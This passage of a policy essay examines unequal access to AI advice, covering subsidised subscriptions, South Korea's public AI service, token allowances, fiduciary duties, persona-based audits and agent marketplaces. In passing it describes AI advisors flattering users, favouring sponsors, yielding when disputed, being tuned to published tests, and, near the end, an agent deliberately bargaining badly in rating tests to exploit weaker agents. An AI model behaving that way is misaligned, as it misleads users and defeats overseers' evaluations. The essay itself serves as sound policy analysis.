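In India, companies went further and gave away paid plans. From November 2025, OpenAI offered Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go. Google and Jio, the country's largest mobile network, offered 18 free months of Google's paid AI plan to customers with unlimited 5G, which left out people with the cheapest phones. These offers may not improve anyone's advice for long. ChatGPT Go, for instance, now has the same chat model as the free plan.

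Governments have tried three versions of the same idea:

| Country | What people get | Condition | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta | One year of ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft 365 Personal | Finish three short courses | About 32,000 people had finished by early November |
| Singapore | Six months of a premium AI tool | Be a citizen aged 18 or over and attend an approved course | Began on September 16 |
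| South Korea | Unlimited chatbot and an agent for public services | None | Opens on December 15 |

OpenAI (2026) announced the Maltese programme in May as the first of its kind in the world. By July, 15,839 of the 29,000 people who had started the courses had finished them, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). The newspaper Illum later reported that about 50,000 people had applied (*Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva*).

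Finishing rates of 55% to 64% are good for a voluntary course. But 32,000 people are under 6% of the roughly 574,000 residents who qualify, and well-educated people can meet a course requirement more easily, as Hansen and Reich found with free university courses. People sign up with their national electronic identity, so Malta's government could check this by linking the records to tax data and publishing the share of each income group that finished.

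Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* (2026) estimates that subscriptions for every resident of Malta would cost about $130 million at retail prices, and over £10 billion for a country the size of Britain. Subscriptions for only the people who have finished so far would cost under $8 million. Nobody outside the deal knows what Malta pays, because the government refuses to publish the agreement. It has offered to let one opposition member of parliament read it in confidence.

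The best objection is that in the second year, unless the government pays again, people must either pay $240 themselves or return to the free plan. The AI researcher Pierre-Carl Langlais, quoted in Emerging Europe, compares the offer to the free credits that Amazon and Microsoft used to tie customers to their cloud services. Singapore reduces this risk by letting people choose among several tools, including ChatGPT Plus and the agent Manus (Oh, 2026, *New skills agency opens one-stop career hub*). *Singapore launches over 200 AI courses, new skills centre* (Tan, 2026) gives the terms of Singapore's offer.

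The course may matter more than the subscription. Free and paid ChatGPT differed little in accuracy in OpenAI's August tests, and in the Oxford experiment people failed to use most of what a model could offer. A government could test this by giving some people only the course and others only the subscription, then comparing their decisions a few months later.

Course content also matters. *PA to roll out $7 beginner-friendly AI courses in November* (Liew, 2026) describes 25 short classes in Singapore for people unfamiliar with AI, such as seniors, on topics including photo enhancement and travel planning. An hour learning to ask an AI for a neutral table of loans, with every cost in dollars, might save them more money than a class on travel planning. *Free AI training and ChatGPT subscriptions for Grab platform workers, merchants* (Koh, 2026) describes workshops for gig workers that OpenAI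 runs with the ride-hailing company Grab. About 50 female drivers and delivery riders attended the first. The workshops reach people who don't get office training, but OpenAI has little reason to teach them when to distrust ChatGPT.

### South Korea's national service

About 23 million people in South Korea use generative AI, but only about 2 million pay for it, according to Edaily. The government's AI for All programme is mainly for the other 21 million. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* reports that the tender required at least 50% domestic models and an agent that finds benefits people can claim and files the applications. The ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao (Nam, 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). The services are due to launch on 15 December (The Korea Herald,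 2026, *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15*). AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) also mentions help with taxes.

Koreans can already use ChatGPT for free, so a second free chatbot adds little unless it is better or more trustworthy. The agent adds more, because someone who has never heard of a benefit can't ask a chatbot how to claim it, and ChatGPT's free plan can't log in to a government website for her. *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens through messenger, texts* (Nam, 2026) reports that people will also be able to reach the service by phone call and text message, which should help those who struggle with apps. The clearest sign of success would be a rise in benefit claims among people who were entitled to money and had never asked for it.

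Quality is harder to predict. The state is supplying the three operators with 512 Nvidia B200 chips this year, which is one for every 100,000 residents. The operators presumably have their own chips too, but they could still save money by using small models for a service with no usage limits. They also have other products to sell. Kakao, for example, runs payment and shopping services, and an agent that makes reservations and payments could favour them. The government could forbid this in its contracts and test for it. People may also not want to tell a state-sponsored service about a visa problem or undeclared income.

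Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, is enthusiastic about the programme but writes that the capacity to evaluate its effects "remains to be built". The cabinet's budget for 2027 raises the science ministry's AI spending by 84%, to $6.3 billion, and doubles funding for AI safety technology to $10 million, equal to about 0.16% of that spending.

### A token allowance

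Frazier wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, which he calls a Token Floor. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers, and people could spend them on any certified model. The money could come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI companies, or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises phone and internet connections. Frazier insists on a choice of providers so that the programme doesn't become a subsidy for one company. For the same reason he rejects Altman's older idea of giving every citizen a slice of a future OpenAI model.

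An allowance equal to the retail price of ChatGPT Plus would cost $64 billion a year for about 265 million American adults. An allowance of $2 a month would cost about $6 billion a year, and bulk discounts would lower both figures. Most of that money would go to people who could pay for themselves or who rarely use AI. Frazier's reply to the charge of needless intervention in a thriving market is that interstate highways created business for private transport companies rather than replacing them.

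A more serious objection is that tokens give people access to a capable advisor but don't ensure that it serves their interests. A recipient could spend the whole allowance on an advisor that flatters her or favours a lender. The government could fix this by refusing to certify any provider that lets sponsors change its answers, and this rule might do more good than the tokens themselves.

### Libraries and open-weight models

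A library, charity or credit union could run its own open-weight model and have its staff help people use it. This would address three causes of unequal advice (price, sponsors and skill). The staff's help may be the most valuable part, since an AI tutor in the school trials worked best where teachers led the sessions. Switzerland's public universities have built their own open model, Apertus, trained on more than 1,000 languages. It might eventually help people whom commercial models serve badly.

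So far there is little sign of demand for such services. Fortune reports that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a corporate spending platform, use open-source or Chinese models, although businesses have good reason to save money. Households have less reason to switch from a free chatbot they already know.

Governments can also withdraw funding. The US government cancelled a digital equity programme that included $1.44 billion for state plans and $1.25 billion for community groups. Brookings, a think tank, says the cancellation put local computer training and technical support at risk. Even when help is available, many people may not take it up. In Britain, cheap broadband was available to people on benefits, but most households that qualified never signed up.

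A charity that builds its advisor on a commercial model depends on the company that sells the model. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) proposes banning model providers from unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality. The ban is meant to protect start-ups that compete with the providers' own products, but it could also protect a charity that gives debt advice.

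### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors must put their clients and patients first. The law professor Jack Balkin proposed in 2016 that companies holding people's personal data should owe them similar duties, as "information fiduciaries". Under such a duty, the provider of an AI advisor would have to design it to serve the user, and a user or regulator could sue if it favoured someone else. The duty would address both advice skewed by commercial interests and flattery that a company tolerates because it keeps people subscribing.

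Khan and Pozen (2019), in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, object to giving companies a fiduciary duty to their users because directors already owe duties to shareholders. If profits depend on advertising, the two duties conflict, and a court may not resolve the conflict in the user's favour. A similar duty also didn't reliably prevent misconduct among American brokers.

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general duty of this kind for chatbots. The United States has no comprehensive AI law, as Haggard notes, so protection depends on older laws. A registered investment adviser must serve the client's interests even if software gives the advice. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive business practices, which include breaking a public promise. If OpenAI let advertisers influence ChatGPT's answers, the commission could therefore have a case,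 but it would first have to discover the influence.

European law is stronger in one respect. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pushed a desperate borrower towards a ruinous loan might break this rule, but one that sold a surgeon an overpriced flight probably wouldn't. Haggard reports that the EU has postponed the act's obligations for high-risk systems until December 2027. Those obligations mostly concern AI that makes decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money, so they would do little for someone who asks a chatbot whether to borrow.

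A narrower rule would allow ads beside an answer but ban payments that change the answer. OpenAI says it already works this way, so it would lose no income unless it broke that promise. Shopping and travel assistants would lose income, and they would be harder to regulate because a shop's assistant recommends what the shop sells. The rule could require such an assistant to disclose this and to compare the shop's own products honestly. Banning all advertising would be riskier, because advertising pays for some free use, and Britain's ban on commissions made it harder for people with little money to get human advice.

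Regulators should judge an advisor's replies as well as its instructions, because a system prompt meant to make the advisor loyal can have the opposite effect, as it did with GPT-5.1 in the flight test.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy, but "Sponsored" labels barely changed what shoppers chose in the book experiment. Disclosure would probably work better if companies had to show their sponsorship instructions to a regulator, who could test what the instructions do. Companies might object that their prompts are trade secrets, but the regulator could keep them confidential.

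### The same standards on every plan

A rule could require companies to give every plan the same instructions on honesty and the same safety checks, while still letting them sell larger models and longer reasoning. The instructions would cost companies almost nothing, but safety checks use some computing, so a very strict rule might lead a company to offer free users less.

Current AI laws tend to base their strictest duties on computing power, which is the wrong measure for securing good advice for everyone. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes extra safety duties on systems above a threshold of computing power, and the EU's AI Act has a similar threshold. Most free users get small models, which are the most likely to fall below it. A threshold based on the number of users would cover these models, and the EU already uses one to decide which online platforms face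 its toughest rules.

Companies could also publish test results for each plan and each major language. OpenAI's August comparison of its free and paid models shows that such reporting is feasible. A full report would also cover sycophancy, sponsored advice and languages such as Hindi, in which cheap models did much worse in tests by Bonás and colleagues. Companies would be tempted to tune their models to the published questions, but keeping some questions secret and replacing them regularly would make that harder.

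### An audit with matched profiles

Outside auditors could test AI advisors by posing as customers, much as economists tested financial advisors in Boston. A poor user may get worse advice because she has a cheaper plan, because the model responds to her background, or both. To tell these causes apart, the auditors would need four kinds of accounts, with poor and wealthy personas each on cheaper and more expensive plans.

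Half the accounts would belong to an invented hospital manager who owns her home, and half to an invented cleaner who rents and left school at 16. Each character would use the free plan in some accounts and the paid plan in others. The auditors would first chat with the advisor on each account for several weeks, so that the account's memory resembled a real customer's. They would leave personalisation and advertising on their default settings.

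They would then ask about 300 questions on loans, rent, symptoms, insurance and work. Beforehand, doctors, lawyers and debt counsellors would list what each character needs to hear, since the right advice can depend on income. Graders who don't know which plan was used would record whether an answer left out a needed fact, contained a dangerous error, or recommended a more expensive product without good reason. The user would dispute the advice in a second message to test whether the advisor gives in.

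The results might look like this, in an invented example:

| User | Plan | Answers with a serious fault |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Paid | 8% |
| Manager | Free | 10% |
| Cleaner | Paid | 12% |
| Cleaner | Free | 15% |

Stratification would show up in a comparison between the manager on the paid plan and the cleaner on the free one, whose rate of faulty answers is 7 percentage points higher here. The plan accounts for 2 of those points, since the manager's own rate rises by that much when she stops paying. The other 5 points arise because the model gives the cleaner worse advice than the manager even when both are on the free plan. In this case, buying the cleaner a subscription would lower her rate of faulty answers only from 15% to 12%.

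Auditors should run the test twice. In the first run, both characters would use identical words, so any difference in the answers must come from the accounts. In the second, people whose backgrounds resemble the characters' would write the questions themselves, which would add the effect of wording. Some of those people should also read the answers and say what they would do next.

The number of answers needed from each kind of account is roughly

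*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two fault rates, and 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. To tell 10% from 13%, *n* is about 1,800, or 300 questions put to six accounts of each kind. Answers to the same question tend to be alike, so extra questions would be worth more than extra accounts.

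Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* reports that Frazier told a panel that only people with tokens and chips can do the research needed to hold AI companies to account. That is a real obstacle to some research, but not to this audit, because twelve ChatGPT Plus accounts cost $240 a month. The main expense is grading, since 7,200 answers at five minutes each would take 600 hours, or about $60,000 at $100 an hour. AI graders would be cheaper, but the three that Maier and colleagues used disagreed widely about the same replies, so experts would have to check a large sample.

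The best objection to auditing with invented customers is that they may differ from real ones, and a company might recognise them or close their accounts for breaking its terms of service. A law could protect approved auditors from having their accounts closed. Auditors could also compare their results with conversations donated by real users, as in the study of health advice in four countries.

### Agents for both sides

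A basic agent for everyone, such as South Korea's, would help people who now have no agent when dealing with a landlord or insurer. It would prevent the worst blunders if it used a recent model, but it wouldn't close the gap with an opponent who buys a better agent.

A free AI agent is also useless on websites that block it. Pattison and colleagues propose that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to send an agent in their place. The agent would have to identify itself and the person it works for. The platform would have to disclose its rules, and could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm and only by the mildest effective means. American law currently gives platforms much more power to restrict agents, including the right to sue under a computer-crime statute if someone gets around their technical barriers. The main objection to the proposal is that criminals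 could pose as authorised agents, so it depends on a reliable way for agents to prove whom they represent.

Marketplaces could go further and match agents of similar strength, as chess sites match players. An independent body would have each agent bargain in standard test cases, rate it, and issue a credential that other agents can verify. A seller with a small model would then mostly meet buyers with small models, and neither would lose money to a much stronger opponent.

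The idea is untested and has weaknesses. A strong agent could deliberately bargain badly in the tests to earn a low rating and then exploit weaker ones, so the marketplace would have to update ratings from real deals. Two weak agents may also miss deals that would have benefited both owners. A marketplace could avoid both problems by giving everyone the same strong model, as Anthropic did in two of its four markets, but both sides would then have to trust the marketplace. Matching also works only where people can choose whom to deal with, and a tenant whose landlord has a higher-rated agent can't ask for a different landlord.
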